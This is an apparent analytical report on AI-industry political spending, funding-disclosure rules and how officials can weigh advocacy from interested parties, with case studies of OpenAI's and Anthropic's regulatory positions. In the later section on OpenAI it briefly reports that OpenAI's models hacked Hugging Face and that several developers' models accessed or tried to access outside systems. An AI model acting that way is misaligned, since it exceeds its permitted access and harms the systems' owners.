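Win records like these are weak evidence of influence, because a network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. AI super PACs also preferred safe seats in the autumn. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone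 to contested general election races.

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Public First Action's share of that was about $13 million, based on Sledge's total for the two networks, or about $15 million according to Stan.

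Bores came a close second, which was the result Leading the Future had paid for, but it is much less clear that the group caused his defeat. His supporters outspent it by more than two to one, and its attacks turned a local primary into national news and raised his profile. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act had already become law. Fortune (2026) concluded soon afterwards from 35 elections that "AI companies are getting very little in return".

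Public First Action may have decided a primary in North Carolina. It spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by a little more than 1,000 votes. Axios judged in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) that the money had "likely helped". The advertisements would have decided the result if they had won over about 550 people who were going to vote for her opponent, at roughly $3,000 each. That seems possible, but nobody has measured how many votes the advertisements changed.

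In November, Leading the Future lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, estimates the AI spending in support of Graham at just under $4.1 million. White also reports mixed results for Public First Action. The group spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, but a Republican it had backed in an Alabama primary lost in November.

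The 2026 midterm results don't show that AI money costs candidates votes. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who backed them. Voters were also angry about data centres. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who attacked AI super PACs by name, won his state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), but one win can't show that the attacks helped him. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right, but he also had good reason to want less attention on his company's president.

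### Whether it changed any bills

The Campaign Legal Center writes that corporations tend to get "the policies they bought and paid for". There is no good evidence of this for AI from the 2026 elections, partly because the new members of Congress can't vote on anything until they take office in January 2027.

When a network supports a politician who already agrees with it, that is weak evidence that its money influenced him. Leading the Future spent $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, who introduced the main House bill on advanced AI. But he supported preemption before the network existed, so its money can't explain that position. The independent audits in his bill are also closer to what Public First Action wants.

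Fear is the more plausible route to influence. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage comes from lawmakers' worry that it will spend against them. A legislator who watched Leading the Future put $8 million into defeating Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and no election result or voting record would show it.

Researchers could look for this effect in the states by counting the AI safety bills legislators introduced before and after the campaign against Bores. They could then compare legislators planning to run for Congress, who have the most to fear from a super PAC, with colleagues who aren't. If those planning to run became noticeably more cautious than their colleagues, the money would have had an effect even though most of the candidates it backed in close races lost.

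## What has to be disclosed, and whether disclosure works

Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future are public because US election law requires super PACs to name their donors. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, could therefore report the $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave alongside the voluntary safety agreement Brockman had signed for OpenAI. Most other payments that shape AI policy advice fall under different rules, and some fall under none. No general US law requires researchers or advocacy groups to tell officials who funds them.

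### Lobbying and election reports

Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, a paid person counts as a client's lobbyist if they contact covered officials more than once and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they work for that client over any three months. Research meant to support those contacts counts towards the 20%. An organisation that employs lobbyists has to register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). A policy director who lobbies for seven hours of a 40-hour week is at 17.5%, so she doesn't count as a lobbyist, regardless of how many officials she contacts.

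The filings show who lobbies and for which client, but often not who funds the client. A donor has to be named only if it gives more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. The guidance classes "merely donating" as passive. An AI company could therefore give an advocacy group $1 million to lobby Congress and stay out of the group's filings, as long as it left the planning and supervision to the group.

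Taking a leading role in forming a coalition counts as active participation. If OpenAI's child-safety coalition had registered to lobby Congress instead of working in California, it would probably have had to name OpenAI.

Election reports identify donors much better. A super PAC names everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. But the last report before a general election only covers donations up to 20 days before the vote, so voters don't learn about later donors until about a month after the election.

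### Tax returns

US nonprofits file a yearly tax return that anyone can read, but the public copy usually leaves out donors' names. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* lists two exceptions, private foundations and political organisations. A 501(c)(3) still has to give the IRS the names of its large donors in confidence. Regulations published in May 2020 ended that requirement for 501(c)(4)s and trade associations, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting donors names to IRS no longer required for certain nonprofits* (2020), but these groups must keep the names on file in case the IRS asks for them.

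Even the confidential list is incomplete. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity with broad public support lists only donors who gave at least $5,000 and more than 2% of its total contributions. For a charity that raises $50 million in a year, the cutoff is $1 million. Fees for services don't count as contributions. OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath bought 300 mathematics problems, so it would probably have counted as a fee.

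Funding is easier to trace through the funder's disclosures when the funder is a nonprofit. Foundations and charities list the grants they make, which is why Good Ventures' support for the Horizon fellowship is on record. AI companies and individual investors publish no equivalent list.

Tax returns also arrive late. With an extension, a nonprofit whose accounts follow the calendar year can file its 2026 return in November 2027, more than 22 months after a gift made in January 2026. Laws can pass in less time than that, and California's chatbot rules went from joint ballot measure to signed law in eight months.

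### Testimony to Congress

The House has a disclosure rule for hearings, known as Truth in Testimony. It covers witnesses who don't appear on behalf of a government. As the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out, they must provide:

- a CV
- any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that they or an organisation they represent received in the past 36 months and that relate to the hearing
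- whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject

The committee publishes these statements a day before the hearing if it can, and at the latest a day after the witness appears.

The rule doesn't cover company grants or shares. A professor could testify against testing requirements for AI models without mentioning that an AI company pays for half her laboratory or that she owns $5 million of its stock, though she would have to mention an unpaid seat on its board. Dr Hale, the invented scientist whose laboratory had such a grant, was advising a Senate committee and might not have had to fill in any form. The Senate had no disclosure requirement for witnesses shortly before the Congress that began in January 2025, according to Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*.

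Many House witnesses also leave their employer's funding off the form by testifying in a "personal capacity". Responsible Statecraft counted 137 think-tank witnesses at the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021, 90 of whom testified this way. The witnesses' think tanks had received at least $20 million from large Pentagon contractors, none of which was reported because the form had no question about it.

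The House Armed Services Committee does ask witnesses about contractors. At a committee hearing on swarms of autonomous drones, a think-tank witness listed funding from three weapons makers. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which wants a less military foreign policy and so has its own reason to draw attention to arms makers. But readers can easily check its point about the form against the rule, and the point also applies to AI companies.

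### California and the European Union

California requires a sponsored political committee to include its sponsor's full name in its own, where people are more likely to see it. A committee that gets most of its money from one source may count as sponsored. If several sponsors belong to the same industry or group, the committee's name can identify the group instead, according to the California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Committee Naming Requirements* (2020). Most political advertisements must also carry the committee's name. The naming rule is why "sponsored by OpenAI" appears in the registered name of the child-safety coalition, though not in its emails.

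The EU's Transparency Register requires more disclosure about funders than US lobbying law does. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, organisations have to register before certain activities, such as meeting a commissioner. Companies and trade associations estimate what they spend on lobbying. Groups that don't represent commercial interests publish their budgets and name any contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the total.

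The percentage threshold makes the rule weaker for large groups. A think tank with a €1 million budget would have to name an AI company that gave it €400,000. One with a €5 million budget could take the same amount without naming the company, even though the money would pay for just as many researchers.

### Journals and conferences

Most scientific journals require authors to declare funding and competing interests. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has required this since 2020, and its rule covers the three years before submission. But researchers often publish AI papers first as online preprints, which policymakers can read and cite before any journal's disclosure rules have applied. The paper that introduced FrontierMath first appeared as a preprint.

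Authors also don't always follow the rules. Meta's research blog lists more than 1,000 people who have received its grants or fellowships, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The comparison is rough, because some recipients may have published nothing relevant and databases miss some acknowledgements. More tellingly, several papers named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that many researchers don't regard company money as a conflict, and don't think these authors meant to hide anything.

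### What the rules revealed in each case

| Case | Payment or tie | Rule that applied | What it revealed | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | OpenAI's payment for 300 problems | None; naming OpenAI needed its consent | Nothing | Revised paper, December 2024; terms published in January 2025 |
| METR | Free model use | Tax return, which omits donated services | Probably nothing | METR's website |
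| Horizon fellows | $30.1 million in grants, 2022–2024 | Tax returns | Good Ventures' $11.8 million, but not who was behind another $14 million | Public filings, often over a year later |
| Austin trip | About $1,774 per aide | House travel rules | Costs, agenda and travellers, but not the sponsor's regular donors | Public filings after the trip |
| Child-safety coalition | OpenAI's funding, with $10 million pledged for the ballot measure | California's naming and ownership rules | OpenAI's sponsorship, to anyone who checked state records | Press report, April 2026 |
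| Leading the Future | $25 million from the Brockmans | Election finance law | Donors and amounts, to the public | Periodic public reports |
| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic | Tax law, which lets the group withhold donors' names | Nothing | Anthropic's announcements, February and July 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | Members' jobs, grants and other interests | The panel's founding resolution | Declarations, to the UN only | Members' public biographies, funders' records and press reports |

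The law revealed the most about Leading the Future, the most openly political of the eight, and the least about FrontierMath, METR and Public First Action. METR and Anthropic published information that the law let them keep private, while OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became widely known only after a contractor complained.

### Payments that escape the rules

Donated services are the easiest kind of support to miss. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* tells nonprofits to report gifts of property but not of services. A nonprofit laboratory that receives $500,000 worth of chips from an AI company reports the gift on its tax return, but it probably doesn't report $500,000 worth of free model use, because running a model for someone is a service. The laboratory could fix this by publishing the value of its free use at the company's list price. Early access to an unreleased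 model has no list price, but the laboratory can still disclose that it had access.

None of the US forms described here records what a donor owns. A think tank could name every donor and still leave readers unaware that one of them has most of his wealth in a single AI company. Requiring every donor to publish a portfolio would be intrusive and mostly pointless, so nonprofits would have to ask their largest donors what they own.

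Passing money through a second nonprofit can hide the original donor even where disclosure rules are good, as happened with Horizon and Public First Action. The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats have repeatedly introduced in Congress, would require groups that spend on elections to name donors of $10,000 or more, including those who give through intermediaries. Republicans blocked it in the Senate in 2022 on a 49–49 vote. It wouldn't help with Horizon, which doesn't spend on elections.

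Contracts can also forbid disclosure, as Epoch's contract with OpenAI did until OpenAI agreed to let Epoch name it. A committee or journal could ask people whether any agreement prevents them from naming a funder. Someone bound by such a contract could usually answer yes without naming the funder, and officials would then know that the disclosure was incomplete.

### Voluntary rules

Some organisations go further than the law requires. The mildest step is to publish a list of donors, as Epoch AI does. Others refuse money from certain sources. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, takes no corporate donations. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism also refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies.

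AI Now can refuse company money more easily than an evaluator could. It mainly studies the industry's power and its effects on the public, which it can do without access to unreleased models. A group that tests models would have to raise much more money elsewhere if it refused free use of them as well as cash.

Funders can adopt voluntary rules too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced $2 million for a research network that is developing ways to measure AI's risks and benefits for children (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). The research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). The public learned the amount and purpose at the start, which didn't happen with the coalition earlier that year. But control over conclusions doesn't determine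 who chooses the teams, and research on measurement depends heavily on what the teams decide to measure.

Voluntary rules can cover things that the law can't easily cover, such as a donor's shares. Their weakness is that the organisation writes, interprets and can change its own rules, usually without outside checks.

### What people do with a disclosure

Disclosure is supposed to help people judge advice better, and researchers have tested whether it does. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess how much money was in jars of coins. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jars closely.

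The experiment had three versions. In one, advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was high, and the guessers learned about this conflict in only one of those two.

| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

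Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict raised their suggestions by a further $4.00 when the guessers knew about it. Guessers who knew were more sceptical, going $6.02 below the advice rather than $3.35, but the extra $2.67 didn't offset the extra $4.00. The average jar held about $18, and the average guess with disclosure was close to that only because high and low guesses cancelled out. Guessers earned less with disclosure than without it, and their advisers earned more.

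Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure might make advice more biased. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, and one who has disclosed a conflict may feel freer to be biased. Both seem plausible for a company lobbyist, whose interest everyone knows, but they are less plausible for a scientist who has to defend a published result to other experts and has a lot to lose by exaggerating.

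In a later experiment, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. More of them avoided the conflict when they had to disclose it. That may be the best argument for disclosure in AI policy, because many of the conflicts there are avoidable. A think tank that knows its donor list will be public may turn down a gift it would otherwise have accepted.

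How people learn of a conflict also affects how they respond to it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people who heard about a conflict from the adviser trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the information came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A congressional aide would therefore do better to read about a visitor's funding the day before a meeting than to hear about it from the visitor at the meeting.

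#### Discounting good research

People can also discount too much after a disclosure. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or no funder. Of 503 doctors, 269 replied.

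The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But compared with naming no funder, naming a company as the funder cut by 37% the odds that they would rate a trial as more rigorous, and by 32% the odds that they would be more willing to prescribe the drug. Compared with government funding, it cut the odds that they would be more willing to prescribe by 48%. The reduction was about the same for the best trials as for the worst.

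Some of that penalty was probably sensible, given the funding effect in drug trials. But a reader who marks down every company-funded study by the same amount loses useful evidence. An official who learned only that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath might have dismissed the whole benchmark, when the more specific concern was that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions.

Disclosure may also have no effect. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (Leslie John and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal that covered nearly 1,500 manuscripts and about 3,000 reviews. Some reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations before judging the paper and others didn't. The two groups' average quality ratings differed by about 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The reviewers were experts doing their usual work, so the result may be a better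 guide to practice than a survey about invented trials.

Voters seem to react somewhat more. In a 2013 experiment, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement from an outside group. Those who also learned who funded the group were less likely to turn against the candidate it attacked. This result suggests the networks' hidden donors could matter to voters, though people in an experiment pay attention to information they might never see during a campaign.

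None of these experiments involved legislators or their aides, and none used research on AI. Researchers could easily adapt Kesselheim's design by sending aides summaries of AI safety tests and varying both the funder and the quality of the test. If disclosure works well, aides should become more doubtful about the weak company-funded tests and stay fairly confident in the strong ones.

For now, the evidence supports disclosing more than a funder's name. An official who is told only that OpenAI paid for a benchmark has to guess how much to discount a score. If the disclosure adds that OpenAI owns the problems and has most of the solutions, the official has something specific to check.

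### Remedies beyond disclosure

Recusal removes a person from a decision but lets them keep their other work. It may leave too few experts, especially in AI, where many of the best-informed people work for the companies or have recently left them. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of the US drug regulator's advisory committees. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict in 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of members stepped aside. When the researchers recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts, support for the drugs was often lower, but the majority decision stayed the same in every case.

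Recusal wouldn't have changed which side won, so the conflicts may have done little damage, but the committee would also have lost little by excluding those votes. We also can't tell from a recount how the discussion would have gone without those members. A sensible compromise is to let experts with conflicts answer technical questions, then have them leave before the committee deliberates.

A pooled fund would still use company money but stop a company from choosing its own assessor. Little expertise would be lost, provided that assessors still had access to the models, and everyone could still fund their own research. Public funding reduces companies' control further, because they no longer decide whether the work is done. However, publicly funded organizations have to compete with industry salaries, and legislators can withdraw their funding, as they did with Congress's Office of Technology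 Assessment. These organizations also need a law or an agreement to get access to a company's models.

Bans on industry-funded research remove the financial tie most completely, but they also exclude the most expertise. Several medical journals, including the BMJ, refuse research funded by the tobacco industry. They lose little by this because public health doesn't depend on tobacco companies for knowledge. A journal that refused all work funded by AI companies would lose much of the research on the most advanced models, and the companies would probably publish it on their own websites without outside review.

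#### Freedom of association

The US Constitution also limits donor disclosure rules. People have a right to join and support groups, and publicity can expose them to harassment. For this reason, the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights group, in 1958. In 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, it struck down California's demand that charities give the state their confidential lists of large donors. California had promised to keep the lists private, but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online.

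The Court has been much more willing to accept laws that require disclosure of election spending. A law that required every think tank to publish all its donors would therefore be more likely to be struck down than one aimed at super PACs and the groups that fund them.

Donors in AI policy face this risk too, as OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics showed. Someone giving $500 to one of those groups might reasonably prefer to stay anonymous. A high disclosure threshold would protect most of these donors and still cover gifts large enough to influence a group. A fixed amount would work better than a share of the group's budget, which would let large groups leave out large gifts.

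The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules and better enforcement of the separation between super PACs and candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and rich individuals spend unlimited sums on elections. Overturning it would require a new Supreme Court majority or a constitutional amendment, and would restrict AI safety donors as much as OpenAI's president. Researchers who studied corporate capture point to calls for binding rules on contact between government and industry, the University of Edinburgh reports. Such rules could require officials to disclose their meetings without limiting anyone's donations.

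For research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals ask about conflicts several times during publication, audit past papers and share a database of declarations. They would also let journals retract papers whose authors failed to disclose conflicts. Retraction seems too harsh when an author forgot a minor tie and the findings are sound. A prominent correction would give readers the information they need. The proposal to have reviewers and editors disclose conflicts too is stronger, since readers almost never learn about their ties.

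The easiest reform for Congress would be to add company funding to the House witness form, as Responsible Statecraft proposes, and to end the exemption for people who testify in a personal capacity. For AI hearings, the form could ask about money, free use of AI models and shares worth more than a set amount, over the same 36 months that already apply to federal grants. The House could do this by changing its own rules, without the Senate or the president, and individual committees can already add questions. Witnesses would need perhaps an hour to answer, and committees would have to check some of the answers. Responsible Statecraft reports a proposal to let the House Ethics Committee bar witnesses who break the disclosure rules from testifying again.

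## How to judge advocacy from an interested party

An official who knows who pays a speaker still has to decide how much to believe. Suppose a lobbyist for an AI company tells a Senate aide that complying with many different state laws wastes money, and that the company's own tests found nothing dangerous in its newest model. Knowing who employs him should affect how the aide treats the claim about the tests much more than how she treats the argument about state laws.

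### Arguments and testimony

An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of their claim. One form rejects a claim because of the speaker's job or financial interests, as in "you work for OpenAI, so you would say that". This is a fallacy when the speaker has offered an argument, because an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whoever states it. The aide can look up how many states have AI laws and how much they differ, and the argument would be just as strong if an economist with no industry ties had made it.

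Testimony is different because the aide can't repeat the company's tests. Her only reason to believe the result is that the company reported it, and that reason is weaker if the company profits from a reassuring report. The philosopher Douglas Walton argues in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) that pointing out a speaker's bias is legitimate when the speaker's credibility matters. One of his examples is a woman who says that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and turns out to sit on the board of a coal company. Her board seat gives listeners a reason to check her evidence more carefully, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate.

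In October 2026 Sam Altman said that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is a value judgment, which anyone can accept or reject without trusting Altman. If he estimated how much harm to expect, anyone who accepted the estimate on that basis would be relying on his word.

Most advocacy mixes the two, because even a good argument depends on which facts the speaker chose. The lobbyist may not have mentioned that few of the state laws apply to his company. So the aide can judge his reasoning without considering who pays him, but knowing who pays him helps her guess what he left out.

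### Cheap talk, silence and alliances

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a well-informed speaker can convey to a listener with different goals when talking costs nothing and nobody can check what the speaker says. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a regulator thinks every level equally likely. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires. The company wants them 10 points laxer. If the regulator believed exact figures, a company whose model was at 60 would report 50. The regulator can work this out, so it can't rely on exact figures from the company.

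A rough report can still be honest. Suppose the company can report the danger only as "low" or "high", and the regulator responds with a strictness of 35 or 85. If the danger is 80, the company would like a strictness of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it reports "high". If the danger is 60, it would like 50, which is closer to 35, so it reports "low". The dividing line is a danger of 70, where the company's preferred strictness of 60 is equally far from both responses. The regulator's responses also make sense, because 35 and 85 are the midpoints of the ranges 0 to 70 and 70 to 100.

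In this version of the model, the number of levels the company can credibly distinguish is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

where *b* is the gap between what the two sides want, as a fraction of the scale. A gap of 2 points allows five levels and a gap of 10 allows two. At 25 points or more, the regulator learns nothing. An official can therefore learn something from a company that wants nearly the same rules, but should trust its general direction more than its precise numbers.

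Silence can be informative when listeners can check the facts, as Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose an outside test gives AI models scores from 1 to 5, each equally common. Developers can withhold their scores but can't fake them. A developer with a 5 publishes. The silent ones then average 2.5, so those with a 3 or 4 look better if they publish too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so the 2s publish and anyone still silent must have a 1.

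Readers can treat silence as a sign of bad scores only if everyone knows that the scores exist and developers have no other reason to withhold them. AI companies often do have another reason, since test details can help an attacker or a competitor. Silence is more suspicious when that reason doesn't apply, for example when a company publishes nine scores and leaves out a tenth from the same set of tests.

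Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) explains how moral and commercial interests can support the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors every Sunday. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could please both while quoting only the Baptists. The bootleggers' profits don't show that the ban was a bad idea.

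When an interested party supports a law, the details are worth reading closely. US air-pollution rules of the late 1970s made new coal power plants install equipment to remove sulphur, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern mines wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let plants switch to low-sulphur coal instead. Congress acted because of concern about pollution, but the mines' interest helps explain why the rules required the equipment.

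### How much an endorsement is worth

Suppose legislators are considering 1,000 rules, of which 300 would serve the public, so a rule picked at random has a 30% chance of being good. The table shows how much a company's endorsement changes that chance when the company profits from the rule and when the rule costs it money. The probabilities are invented.

| | Company profits from the rule | Rule costs the company |
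|---|---|---|
| Chance it endorses a good rule | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance it endorses a bad rule | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Good rules it endorses | 270 | 120 |
| Bad rules it endorses | 560 | 35 |
| Share of endorsed rules that are good | 33% | 77% |
| Share of the other rules that are good | 18% | 21% |

The company endorses nearly every rule that makes it money, so its endorsement of such a rule raises the chance that the rule is good only from 30% to about 33%. Its endorsement of a rule that would cost it money raises that chance to about 77%.

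The same calculation works for any figures:

odds after = odds before × (chance of endorsing a good rule ÷ chance of endorsing a bad rule)

The starting odds that a rule is good are 3 to 7. The company is 1.125 times as likely to endorse a good rule as a bad one when the rule is profitable, and 8 times as likely when it is costly. How much an endorsement should change the odds depends only on this ratio, not on how likely the company is to endorse rules in general.

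When a company declines to endorse a rule that would cost it money, the chance that the rule is good falls only from 30% to 21% (last row of the table), because the company turns down most such rules, good or bad. Officials should therefore not treat a company's opposition to an expensive rule as strong evidence that the rule is bad.

### Five questions to ask

These ideas suggest five tests for a claim from someone with a stake in it:

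- Does the position cost the speaker anything? If not, the speaker would probably have taken it anyway.
- Did it change when the speaker's money or market position changed? A view that survives a change in the speaker's interests is more credible than one that follows them.
- Do people with opposite interests agree? They are unlikely to share a reason to mislead.
- Can someone else check the facts? If so, the speaker's honesty matters much less.
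- What did the speaker leave out? The most useful omissions to look for are facts the speaker certainly has and could easily share.

### OpenAI's changing position on regulation

In May 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Licensing would have imposed costs on OpenAI, by then the best-known AI developer, but it could also have held back competitors, as in Stigler's classic account of regulatory capture. Altman did say that the rules shouldn't stop smaller companies from innovating. He also risked little, because he was endorsing an idea rather than a bill with specific duties and penalties. His testimony therefore gave officials little reason to become more confident that licensing was a good policy.

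| Date | What OpenAI asked for | What had recently changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Federal licences for models above a capability threshold | ChatGPT had made OpenAI the best-known developer |
| March 2025 | Voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and protection from state rules on frontier models | The Trump administration had taken office; China's DeepSeek had released a competitive model |
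| June 2026 | Required federal evaluations of the most capable models, without mandatory approval before release | President Trump had ordered a voluntary testing scheme |
| August 2026 | A stronger California law that covers models still in training | OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessment | OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model |

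OpenAI had stopped publicly calling for licensing by early 2025, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article critical of the industry's political spending. In a submission to the White House that March, Lehane (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership and protection from state rules such as SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Axios (2025) described a similar shift among the top AI companies, from asking for regulation to talking about growth and beating China.

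OpenAI's 2025 position does badly on the second test. Models had become more capable since 2023, which is not a reason to want fewer controls, while the political climate and the competition had changed in ways that favoured a lighter approach. OpenAI may have asked only for what it thought the new government would accept. Even so, its policy submission was a poor guide to how much risk the company saw.

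The 2026 changes are harder to interpret because new evidence about risk had also emerged. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, this didn't trigger any disclosure rule under SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. This is probably OpenAI's most credible request because it would have imposed a duty on the company in a situation it had just faced. However, OpenAI had already revealed the incident and needed to repair its reputation.

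On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) exaggerates the change, because the company's June agenda, OpenAI (2026), had already asked Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models. On 15 September, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal third-party audit mandate.

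In the September announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explains that OpenAI reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That is a good reason, and Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* (2026) mentions several incidents in which different developers' models accessed or tried to access outside systems. But the four California bills OpenAI endorsed that day had already passed the legislature, so its support came too late to help them through their hardest votes, though Newsom could still have vetoed them.

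Lehane also writes that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That was true by June 2026, but he doesn't mention that OpenAI had once opposed the law. He also leaves out preemption, which the June agenda supported provided a comprehensive federal framework was in place. Legislators should ask whether OpenAI still wants preemption.

They should also ask whether the government could block a model, because a developer can support compulsory tests and still oppose giving the government power to act on the results. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June Altman was urging Congress to reject mandatory approval before release. In September, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests. But the only gate Lehane describes in the announcement is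 one OpenAI applied to its own model.

### Anthropic and the state bills

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and let the state sue them over serious harm. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, including by removing most of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic didn't formally endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill.

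Amodei's letter deserves some weight because it cautiously supported a bill that would have bound his own company. But he wrote it only after the legislature had softened parts that Anthropic disliked. Those amendments may have improved the bill, and anyone can judge whether they did by reading them.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, about three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. By its own account, then, the company would have to change little to comply, while competitors with weaker practices might have to change more. The endorsement is therefore little evidence that the law is good. It may still be good, and legislators could judge its main requirements, such as published safety frameworks and incident reports, without relying on Anthropic.

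In 2026 Anthropic asked for stricter rules. Amodei attributed this to evidence from the previous few months, above all what Claude Mythos Preview had revealed about cybersecurity. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he proposed in November that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. This position is more burdensome for Anthropic than the preemption OpenAI supports, because Anthropic would still have to follow stricter state laws. But Anthropic's market position had also improved, so it's impossible to tell from the timing whether evidence or interest changed its view.

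In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a joint slowdown could let each company spend less without falling behind the others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days before the essay, but Nvidia sells chips to these companies and could lose sales if they slowed down.

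Employees' views are slightly more informative. In July, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Many of them probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, and they see models before the public does. However, they asked only for the ability to slow down, which does their employers little harm until someone uses it.

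### Anthropic's training delay

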